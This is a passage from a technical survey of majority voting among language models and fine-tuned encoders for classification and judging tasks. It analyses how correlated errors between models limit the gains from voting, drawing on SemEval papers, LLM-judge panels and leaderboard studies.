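Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, ran such votes on answers that US presidents gave in interviews. The models had to label each answer a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent. The best of eight fine-tuned encoders had a macro-F1 of 65.1, and their vote scored 70.5. The best of three prompted language models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B) scored 71.9, and their vote scored 78.1. These scores may be too high because they come from the 308 development items that the group also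 used to choose its settings. The language-model vote did no worse on separate test data, scoring 80, but the paper gives no test scores for the individual models.

Adding encoders trained on different text helped more than adding similar ones. Voting among four encoders with English pretraining scored 65.6, only half a point above the best of them at 65.1. Four multilingual encoders were weaker individually, the best scoring 62.9, but their vote reached 68.2. Combining all eight gave the 70.5.

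Turk and colleagues did not combine the encoders with the language models. The encoder vote and the language model vote both most often confused clear replies with ambivalent ones, the distinction on which human annotators agreed least. A mixed vote would probably have made errors on the same answers.

*An Ensemble Classification Approach in A Multi-Layered Large Language Model Framework* (Hamdi, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to prepare text for the voters, but not to vote. The task is to sort Arabic posts about symptoms into seven medical fields. For each post, Llama 3 produced a cleaned-up version, a summary, and a list of the medical terms. The group then fine-tuned three Arabic encoders on the original posts and on the posts combined with each kind of Llama output, which gave twelve voters.

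The best of the twelve scored 75.55%, and a vote of all twelve scored 79.94%. Some smaller panels did slightly better, at 80.56%, but the group found them by comparing many combinations. The three encoders that saw only the original posts gained almost nothing by voting. The best of them scored 74.92%, and their vote scored 75.24%. The three that saw summaries scored 64.89%, 65.94% and 74.92%, and their vote scored 63.64%, less than any of them. The reported percentages fit a test set of 319 posts, so the full panel's gain of 4.4 points would be only 14 posts.

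### Which kind of model is more accurate

Large language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but they still do not consistently beat fine-tuned encoders on classification.

The language models did better than the encoders on the presidential interviews, where the encoders had only 3,448 training examples. In the radiology experiment, with 280 training reports, the best language model did better on the two rarer labels. The encoders had slightly higher overall accuracy (95% against 94%) because they were better at recognising the common "no incidentaloma" cases.

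Encoders did better in other recent tests. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares them with language models including GPT-5.5-mini and Gemma 4, and finds that a fine-tuned RoBERTa is often the most accurate. *ICT-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) reports that, in a competition to score the sentiment of reviews on numerical scales, a combination of encoders beat a fine-tuned GPT-OSS 120B on nine of ten data sets. The combination also beat Kimi K2 Thinking, which had one worked example in its prompt, on all ten.

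Results on financial sentiment are mixed. In *FinSentLLM* (2025), FinBERT's accuracy ranged from 88% to 97% across data sets and GPT-4o mini's from 83% to 95%, while GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. But in *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025), fine-tuned language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters consistently beat a fine-tuned FinBERT. Fine-tuning made FinBERT worse on some of the data.

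The amount of labelled data probably explains part of this pattern, since encoders depend on it much more than prompted language models do. Label quality may matter too. Elbouanani and colleagues won the Arabic part of their competition by ten points, and suggest that inconsistent training labels hurt their prompted models less than other teams' fine-tuned models.

### When a vote beat its best member

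The table collects the results of the votes. Accuracy and macro-F1 are both scored out of 100, but a one-point gain in accuracy is not equivalent to a one-point gain in macro-F1.

| Task | Voters | Measure | Best member | Vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, prefix | 2 language models, 1 encoder | Accuracy | 89.26 | 88.04 | −1.2 |
| Walmart, separate layers | 2 language models, 1 encoder | Accuracy | 88.31 | 89.96 | +1.7 |
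| News sentences | 4 language models, 1 encoder | Macro-F1 | 76 | 79 | +3 |
| Radiology reports, all three labels | 4 runs of 2 language models, 2 encoders | Macro-F1 | 84.57 | 90.23 | +5.7 |
| Presidential interviews | 8 encoders | Macro-F1 | 65.1 | 70.5 | +5.4 |
| Presidential interviews | 3 language models | Macro-F1 | 71.9 | 78.1 | +6.2 |
| Arabic medical posts | 12 encoder versions | Accuracy | 75.55 | 79.94 | +4.4 |

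Panels with only one kind of model gained as much from voting as mixed panels, so voting can help without combining language models and encoders. Differences in the models' training or input seem to matter more. The multilingual encoders were pretrained on different text, the Arabic encoders were given different versions of each post, and Walmart's models gained from voting only after the group changed how the six kinds of pair were handled.

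Similar accuracy among models helps, but it doesn't guarantee that combining them will improve accuracy. Walmart's separate-layers panel improved accuracy with members within 0.3 points of one another, but the Lefort experiment found no gain from combining three fine-tuned models that were within two points. This difference may be partly due to the labels. People labelled the news sentences, radiology reports and interviews by reading them, whereas a headline often doesn't contain enough information to determine how a price will move.

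An encoder can also add less to a panel when language models outnumber it. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* considers a panel of five language models and one encoder, and points out that five language models with the same wrong answer would outvote a correct encoder. The encoder's vote can change the result only when the language models are almost evenly divided, even if it is the most accurate voter.

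The larger gains all come from small tests, ranging from 80 radiology reports to a few hundred sentences, posts or interview answers. In some of these tests, the researchers also chose the voters or their settings using the same items on which they scored the vote. Walmart's test is about a thousand times larger than most of the others, and its best vote gained less than two points.

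## Votes among large language models only

A panel of only language models is easier to set up than a mixed one because it doesn't require training an encoder. The three prompted models in the interview experiment gained six points by voting, but most larger tests have found smaller gains or none. The simplest panel of this kind is a single model that answers the same question several times.

### One model answering repeatedly

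Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so one question can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero a model nearly always gives the same answer. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used the randomness for a voting method called self-consistency, in which a model writes several separate chains of reasoning for a question and the most common final answer is chosen. In an early result reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test with one chain and 74.4% with a vote among 40 chains.

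Panels made of repeated samples from one model come unusually close to the conditions of the jury theorem, because the answers to a given question and prompt are independent draws from one distribution. As the panel grows, its vote settles on the model's most likely answer. *Slim-SC* (2025) points out that this answer can be right even if its probability is below one half.

Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. On the other questions, voting lowers the chance of a right answer, because a single answer is sometimes right by luck and a large vote almost never is. These can be most of the questions on a difficult test. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites Bahuguna's finding that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of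 graduate-level science questions, for one model and on 66% for another.

Althoubi collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, models that reason at length before answering were about 95% accurate before voting and gained 1.1 points from a vote over their eight answers. Models without such reasoning were between 84% and 90% accurate and gained 3.5 points. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors. On the other four tests, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

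Two of the models can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could change reasoning alone. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. With reasoning off, 30% to 38% matched on MATH-500 and about 60% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so choosing randomly among the nine wrong ones would give 11%. With reasoning on, the rates were about 50% and 76%, and the rate rose in all ten pairings of a model with a test. The increase could be partly because a reasoning model fails only on harder problems, but it remained when Althoubi compared the two modes on problems that both got wrong at least twice.

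Reasoning thus makes a model's mistakes more repeatable, and a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. But reasoning also makes mistakes rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting removed a similar share of errors with and without reasoning.

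Stronger models gain little from voting in absolute terms. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the MATH-500 problems with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Loo considers this gain too small to justify fifteen times the computation, though it removes four fifths of the errors. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points, or one question, from voting over 20 answers.

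Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell slightly beyond 15 answers, which Loo attributes to noise from the extra answers. In a plain vote, however, extra independent answers make the result less noisy. The drop may come from a few problems whose most likely answer is wrong, or from chance. Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model's mistakes could also have contributed.

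Combining repeated answers from one model can also improve labelling. In *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*, Niimi (2025) had Llama 3 predict the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews from their text. One run of the 8-billion-parameter version was right 74.9% of the time, and combining five runs raised this to 77.8%. A single run of the 70-billion-parameter version scored 77.9% but took more than twice as long as the five small runs together.

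Niimi took the median of the five ratings, because five votes over five possible ratings often have no clear winner. The median equals the majority rating whenever at least three runs agree, so a majority vote would probably have done about as well. Part of the gain may come from leaving unusable answers, such as a rating outside the scale, out of the median.

### One model with three kinds of input

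Changing the input is another way to get different answers from one model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, all three voters are Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero, and each decides from audio whether a speaker at a council meeting is an official or a member of the public. They differ in the context they receive:

- The first gets five labelled clips from other meetings as examples.
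- The second gets labelled clips of the four speakers nearest in time at the same meeting.
- The third gets three consecutive speakers, with labels for the outer two, and classifies the one in the middle.

On 1,761 speakers, the three voters scored 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and their majority vote scored 87.7%. The vote's one-point lead over the best voter could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but its leads over the other two are statistically significant.

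Independent voters with the same accuracies would have scored 94.3%, so the vote achieved about an eighth of the gain over its best member that independence would have given. The voters' reported agreement beyond chance implies an error correlation of about 0.5. In the beta model, three voters with that correlation would score 87.0%, close to the actual result.

Some of this overlap comes from the design. The labels for neighbouring speakers are the model's own earlier answers. The second voter starts from labels produced with outside examples and refines them over three rounds. The third voter then receives the second one's labels. An early mistake can therefore spread to several voters. Even so, changing the input made the voters differ enough for their vote to beat the average voter by two points, without any additional model.

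### Nine judges from seven families

Votes might be more independent when the models come from different companies. Kohli tested nine models from seven families: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers often use such panels as "judges" to grade the output of other models.

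In two of Kohli's data sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides how a hypothesis relates to a premise. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" follows from it (entailment), "The man is famous" may or may not be true (neutral), and "The man is asleep" can't be true (contradiction). In the third set, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses.

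Each item in these sets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. He drew 1,000 items from each set, taking equal numbers from the thirds with the least, moderate and most disagreement, so many of the items are open to dispute. He also tested the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The table gives the results, with accuracies in percent.

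| Data set | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Best judge | Vote | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, the main set, the vote beat the best judge by two items in a thousand. This is no real difference, especially as Kohli's program broke 11 ties arbitrarily. The vote did do better there than a typical judge, as the nine judges averaged 67.5%. On the other three sets, the vote lost to the best judge by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

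The judges tended to get the same MNLI items wrong. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1%. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. Even when the judges all gave the same label, which happened on 319 items, that label was wrong on 29 of them.

The judges' errors are clearly not independent given the label, so differences in difficulty between labels do not fully explain the overlap. The average error correlation was 0.47 among items labelled "entailment" and 0.48 among those labelled "contradiction". For "neutral" items, the effective number of votes implies a correlation of about 0.34.

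Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.39 between models from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation, at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven remaining judges provided 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.09 from an average panel of seven. He suggests that the best judges make most of their errors on the same hard items.

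Adding judges also helped little. Five judges were worth 1.96 effective votes on average, and nine were worth 2.18. Removing a single judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Other voting rules closed little of the gap between the panel and one whose judges vote independently.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut the effective votes to 1.94. Together with Althoubi's results, this suggests that written reasoning can make errors more alike both within a model and between models. But in Kohli's test, reasoning also lowered the vote's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%, so the result might differ on a task where reasoning helps.

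### Could difficulty explain the judges' shared errors?

Some of the overlap must come from items that are hard for every judge. Kohli therefore built an allowance for difficulty into his independent-vote benchmark:

1. He sorted the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 human labels disagreed.
2. Within each group, he counted how often each judge gave each answer for each correct label.
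3. For every item, a program drew nine votes independently from these frequencies and took the majority, 10,000 times over.
4. He compared the accuracy of these simulated votes with that of the real ones.

On MNLI, the simulated votes were right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real votes. Difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the gap, though with ten groups instead of three it explained about a third on one data set.

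Three groups may be too few, because the simulation treats all items with the same label in a group as equally hard for a given judge. Suppose that, in a group of two-option items, every judge has a 0.9 chance of being right on 60% of the items and a 0.3 chance on the other 40%, and the judges err independently on each item. Their average accuracy is 0.66 and their error correlation is 0.39, much like the real panel's. A vote among nine of them is right 64% of the time, but a simulation based only on their average accuracy predicts 84%. Kohli's method would count this 20-point gap as dependence beyond difficulty, although it is due entirely to differences between the items.

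Smaller groups would fix this only if people disagree more on the items that models find harder, and there is some evidence that they don't. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label, the judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100. On MNLI these panels were worth 5.8 effective votes, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08. Because each draw was independent, this correlation comes only from some items being harder for people than others. It is a fifth of the error correlation between the language models.

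In Kohli's comparison with people, the most common human label defines the correct answer, so people can never be collectively wrong. A misconception that most annotators shared would become part of the answer key and count against any model that avoided it. Kohli therefore goes too far in taking the comparison as a sign that the problem is specific to language models.

Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 come from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label was chosen by even half the annotators. On average, 35% of people chose the models' wrong answer. But the judges also shared a tendency to overuse the contradiction label. About half of these failures were items they wrongly called contradictions, although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions. Kohli's results therefore show how much the overlap in errors reduces the benefit of voting, but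 not how much of that overlap comes from hard items and how much from shared misreadings.

### Legal questions, small judges, trading and citations

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* put 305 four-option questions to a vote among fifteen models. Their accuracies ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of 74.6%. The vote scored 84.3%, above the average but below each of the four best models. Gemini answered 19 more questions correctly than the vote.

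The paper attributes this to correlated errors. Fifteen voters with the same accuracies but independent errors would have been right on more than 98% of the questions, so the result can't be explained just by the weaker models greatly outnumbering the strong ones. The weaker models could outvote Gemini only because they so often chose the same wrong option. This was almost inevitable on some questions. Two of the hardest concerned a resolution whose text the models did not receive, and another concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data.

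The fifteen models had an oracle accuracy of 98.4%, meaning that at least one of them was right on that share of the questions. If fifteen programs each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of the questions. The paper's conclusion that the group collectively "knows" the answer therefore reads too much into oracle accuracy.

Differences in accuracy between the judges hardly matter in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested small models as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges and tested them on 64,824 solutions. The panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, scored 89.55%.

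The best panel's lead of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12, and that panel was the best of ten scored on the same solutions. Its three members had accuracies between 88.75% and 89.55%, so the panel would have reached 96.8% if their errors had been independent. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes, but do not report the correlations. In the beta model, a gain this small corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.7. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key, because a program decided which solutions were correct and, as the paper acknowledges, it may misread unusual formatting.

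The trading models that Zhang studied are an extreme case, with an error correlation of 0.96. Their vote was 60.1% accurate, no better than their average member. But the test covers only the 177 cases in which all three models made a call and the outcome was known. Zhang does not count "hold" as a call, so the test omits any case in which a model recommended holding. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27% of all its calls, but hardly ever when the other two models also made a call. The models might look less alike if the omitted cases were included.

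A majority vote beat its best member in *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs*. Karaca and Eravcı (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify citations in Turkish computer-science articles by purpose, such as supporting or disputing earlier work, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The best single setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash with one example, scored 89.1%, compared with 90.2% for a majority vote.

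This evidence is encouraging but weak. If the scores come from the fifth of the 2,650 citations that the researchers set aside for validation, the gain is about six citations. The researchers do not specify which settings were included in the vote, so readers cannot calculate what independent votes would have scored. The human annotators also saw suggestions from GPT and Gemini models before choosing each label, which may have biased the reference labels towards labels that the voting models tend to agree on.

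### Beating the average judge but not the best

These results seem to conflict with earlier work by Verga and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller, diverse ones and reported better results on six data sets. Kohli resolves the conflict by pointing out that they compared their panels with the average judge, whereas he compares his with the best.

A panel can win one comparison and lose the other. In a small example, three judges answer 100 two-option questions, and judge A is the most accurate.

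| Who is right | Questions | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 70 | Right |
| A and B | 6 | Right |
| A and C | 6 | Right |
| B and C | 4 | Right |
| A alone | 8 | Wrong |
| Nobody | 6 | Wrong |

On 100 questions, judge A scores 90% and the other two score 80% each, for an average of 83.3%. The vote scores 86%. It beats the average because it overrules a single wrong judge on 16 questions and a single right judge on only 8. It scores four points below A because it corrects 4 of A's mistakes but overrules 8 of A's right answers.

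The vote loses because B and C make too many of the same mistakes. If the three judges erred independently, their vote would score 92.8% and beat A as well, despite their unequal accuracy. The vote also lost to the best model on the Colombian questions, where it would have won clearly if the models' errors had been independent.

The next table compares the panels on all three measures, in percent. Kohli and Zhang calculated the independent-vote figures for their own panels, and the others are calculated from the members' reported accuracies.

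| Panel | Average member | Best member | Vote | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council speakers, one model with three inputs | 85.5 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 94.3 |
| MNLI, nine judges | 67.5 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| Colombian law, fifteen models | 74.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | over 98 |
| *SLMJury*, best panel of three | 89.3 | 89.55 | 89.61 | 96.8 |
| Trading calls, three models | 60.1 | – | 59.9 | 64.9 |
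| Turkish citations | – | 89.1 | 90.2 | – |

Among the panels whose average is known, every vote except the trading vote beat its average member. No vote beat its best member by more than about one point. Every vote that has an independent-vote benchmark fell far short of it.

Comparing the vote with the best judge is fair only if the user can identify that judge beforehand, and a judge that excels on one task can be mediocre on a similar one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's judges on SNLI, 6.5 points ahead of the vote. On MNLI, which uses the same three labels, it scored 68.3%, almost four points behind the vote, so a user who had chosen it for its SNLI score would have done better with the vote.

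## How often different models make the same mistakes

The panels described so far had at most fifteen voters, too few to show which kinds of model share the most mistakes. Public leaderboards record hundreds of models' answers to the same questions, so researchers can compare errors pair by pair. They have found that most pairs share far more mistakes than expected by chance, and that two accurate models are especially likely to choose the same wrong answer.

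### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses two leaderboards and a set of job applications. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, and Stanford's HELM also includes commercial ones. The table shows how often, on average, two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
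|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, most with ten options | 42% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance. Some of the closest pairs are easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors because one is a version of the other that can also read images. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and the researchers know of no public statement that links them. A panel can therefore contain near-duplicates even if every member comes from a different company.

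For the job applications, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and subtracted their rating from each model's to get its error. The errors correlated at about 0.65 between models. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because any mistake in a human rating enters both models' errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' and all the noise were independent, the correlation would still be 0.5.

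In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Because the models' rankings overlapped, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong together, but the paper's appendix has enough information to estimate that. Let A be how often two models agree on all questions, E how often they agree when at least one is wrong, and W how often they agree when both are wrong. Then

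P(both right) = (A − E) / (1 − E)

P(both wrong) = (A − P(both right)) / W

For a typical HELM pair from different companies, A is 0.69, E is 0.24 and W is 0.60. Both models are therefore wrong on about 16% of questions, twice the 8% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.4. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.45 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over many pairs, but they are close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine judges.

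### Company, architecture, size and accuracy

The researchers then ran a regression to see which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. For each feature, the table shows the associated change, in percentage points, in how often the two models choose the same wrong answer, with the other features held fixed.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
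| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.3 to +1.4 | +5.4 to +5.5 |
| Product of the two standardised accuracies | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Difference in size larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 | – |

The product in the fourth row is positive when both models are better than average or both are worse, and negative when one is better and the other worse. Pairs with a positive product agree more than their separate accuracies would predict. Among the résumé models, the product again had a clear effect, but the effect of sharing a company was not distinguishable from zero.

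On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two large models agree barely more than two small ones once the regression controls for accuracy and the difference in size between the two models. That difference has an effect about a third as large as that of coming from the same company.

Together, these features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 61% on HELM, so pairs with similar features can still differ a great deal. The published standard errors are tiny and probably understate the uncertainty, because the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models, and one unusual model affects 348 pairs.

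### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Cohen's kappa, as Geirhos and colleagues used it, corrects for accuracy, but it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend it to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice.

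The calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and K the number of options. Independent models would agree at a rate of q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(K − 1).
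3. Subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement, and divide by one minus the expected agreement.

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, the similarity is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A similarity of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and one is the maximum.

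Using probabilities avoids calling two models different when one gives an option 51% and the other gives it 49%, but it also makes the score depend on confidence. Suppose two identical models answer two-option questions and give the correct option the higher probability 60% of the time. Their similarity is 1 if they always put all their probability on one option, but only 0.04 if they always split it 0.6 to 0.4. A rise in similarity could therefore come from models becoming more confident.

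Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. It also rose when they counted only each model's top answer, so the models' growing confidence can't be the whole explanation. A measure of the distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend, but it doesn't correct for accuracy.

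The group concluded that question difficulty is not a major cause of the similarity, which was nearly the same on easy and hard questions and rose slightly on the hardest. But that check averages over all five accuracy groups and defines a hard question as one that few models answer correctly, so it can't rule out that the best models' remaining errors fall on unusual questions. The trend was steeper for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because many of them learned from similar instruction data.

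Using a model with a different architecture might reduce shared mistakes, and one comparison in the appendix offers some evidence. Falcon3 Mamba processes text differently from the transformer design behind almost all other language models. Among the instruction-tuned versions, its similarity was 0.07 to a Llama model and 0.06 to a Mistral model, while a Falcon3 transformer of the same size scored 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues think architecture probably matters less than training data, since Mamba was more similar to the Falcon3 transformer (0.11) than to the Llama or Mistral model. But Mamba's lower scores with those two models could equally mean that architecture does matter, and a comparison with only one Mamba model can't settle the question.

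### Strong models paired with weak ones

The regressions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* can be used to estimate whether a strong and a weak model share fewer errors than two strong ones. The capability trend that Goel and colleagues found doesn't answer this question because it compares only models of similar accuracy. Here, a strong model is one standard deviation above the average accuracy on its leaderboard, and a weak model is one standard deviation below. The predictions below apply the published coefficients to pairs of models from different companies, and with different architectures where the leaderboard records them. The error correlations again come from combining averages, so the second decimal means little.

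| Leaderboard | Pair | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Both wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Strong and strong | 74% | 9% | 0.54 |
| HELM | Strong and weak | 58% | 15% | 0.46 |
| HELM | Weak and weak | 52% | 25% | 0.36 |
| Hugging Face | Strong and strong | 45% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Hugging Face | Strong and weak | 38% | 39% | 0.43 |
| Hugging Face | Weak and weak | 39% | 49% | 0.48 |

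Strong-weak pairs choose the same wrong answer less often than strong-strong pairs, by 16 points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The Hugging Face gap would be about two points wider for a strong-weak pair whose difference in size was one standard deviation above average. In the résumé ratings, errors are also less correlated between a strong and a weak model (about 0.61) than between two strong models (0.74).

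The error correlations differ by less, about 0.07 or 0.08 on each leaderboard. On HELM, the accuracy gap between a strong and a weak model limits their error correlation to about 0.52, so an estimate of 0.46 is close to the maximum.

A weak model can also correct few of a strong model's mistakes. On these estimates, it fails on roughly nine in ten of the questions that a strong model gets wrong on HELM, and on about eight in ten on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A second strong model fails on only six or seven in ten. The second model's errors are more highly correlated with the first's, but it can correct more of the first model's mistakes because it gets more questions right.

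A different experiment by Goel and colleagues gives a similar result for small and large models trained on the same labels. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion on 15 two-option language tasks, including sentiment. Averaged over tasks and pairs, the small model was right on 79.2% of items and the large one on 86.3%. At least one of them was right on 89.2%, which fixes the other figures:

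| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Large model right** | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| **Large model wrong** | 2.9% | 10.8% |

The small model failed on 79% of the items that the large one got wrong, compared with 21% if their errors had been independent. The error correlation was about 0.57, though some of that comes from pooling easy tasks with hard ones. When the two disagreed, the large model was right more than three times out of four. Before this training, how similar the models were depended mostly on the task and hardly varied between pairs of models on the same task.

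The large and small models in the financial headlines experiment had also learned from the same labels. The overlap in errors doesn't show that the models share a method in either case. If the questions had the same order of difficulty for every model, and each model solved all those up to its own level, a weaker model would miss every question that a stronger one missed, even if they used different methods.

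None of the leaderboard figures cover fine-tuned encoders. The closest evidence is the correlation of 0.31 to 0.36 between mDeBERTa and three frontier models on product reviews. This is somewhat below the estimates for pairs of one strong and one weak language model, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

### Models from different families

People often combine models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, to make their errors more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how much this helps. Fifteen open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judged whether claims were true. The claims came from five data sets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one sentence follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

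Their main measure is false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. The earlier formula for joint errors applies to it if each model's error rate is calculated only on false claims.

To compare model families, the researchers used probes instead of the models' written answers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The researchers trained two kinds, which differ in how they find the direction in that activity that separates true claims from false ones.

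| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both probes, but it barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. One reason is that the models with no other family member in the study were less accurate, and they could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, mixed and same-family pairs were equally accurate, and the correlation was still lower in mixed pairs, at 0.30 versus 0.36 with the first probe and 0.38 versus 0.42 with the second. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim was about one point lower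 in mixed pairs with the first probe and no lower with the second. Among pairs of similarly sized models, the differences in correlation were no longer statistically significant, though few such pairs remained.

The formula for joint errors shows why the benefit is small. Suppose two models each accept 22% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 11.0% to 9.3%. Lowering each model's error rate from 22% to 19%, with the correlation unchanged, has about the same effect. A modest improvement in accuracy therefore helps about as much as using models from different families.

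These results apply only indirectly to votes, which count written answers. When the researchers adjusted the models' written yes-or-no answers so that "true" was as common as in the probes' outputs, overall false agreement was 13.3% for the written answers and 9.1% for the first probe. The error correlations were similar, 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes, so the probes had less false agreement because they were more accurate.

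False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs and data sets. Testing candidates on labelled examples is therefore a better way to find a useful second model than choosing one from another family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that sharing a company had a fairly small effect in the HELM data, but that sharing an architecture had a larger effect in the Hugging Face leaderboard data.

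### Questions that every model gets wrong

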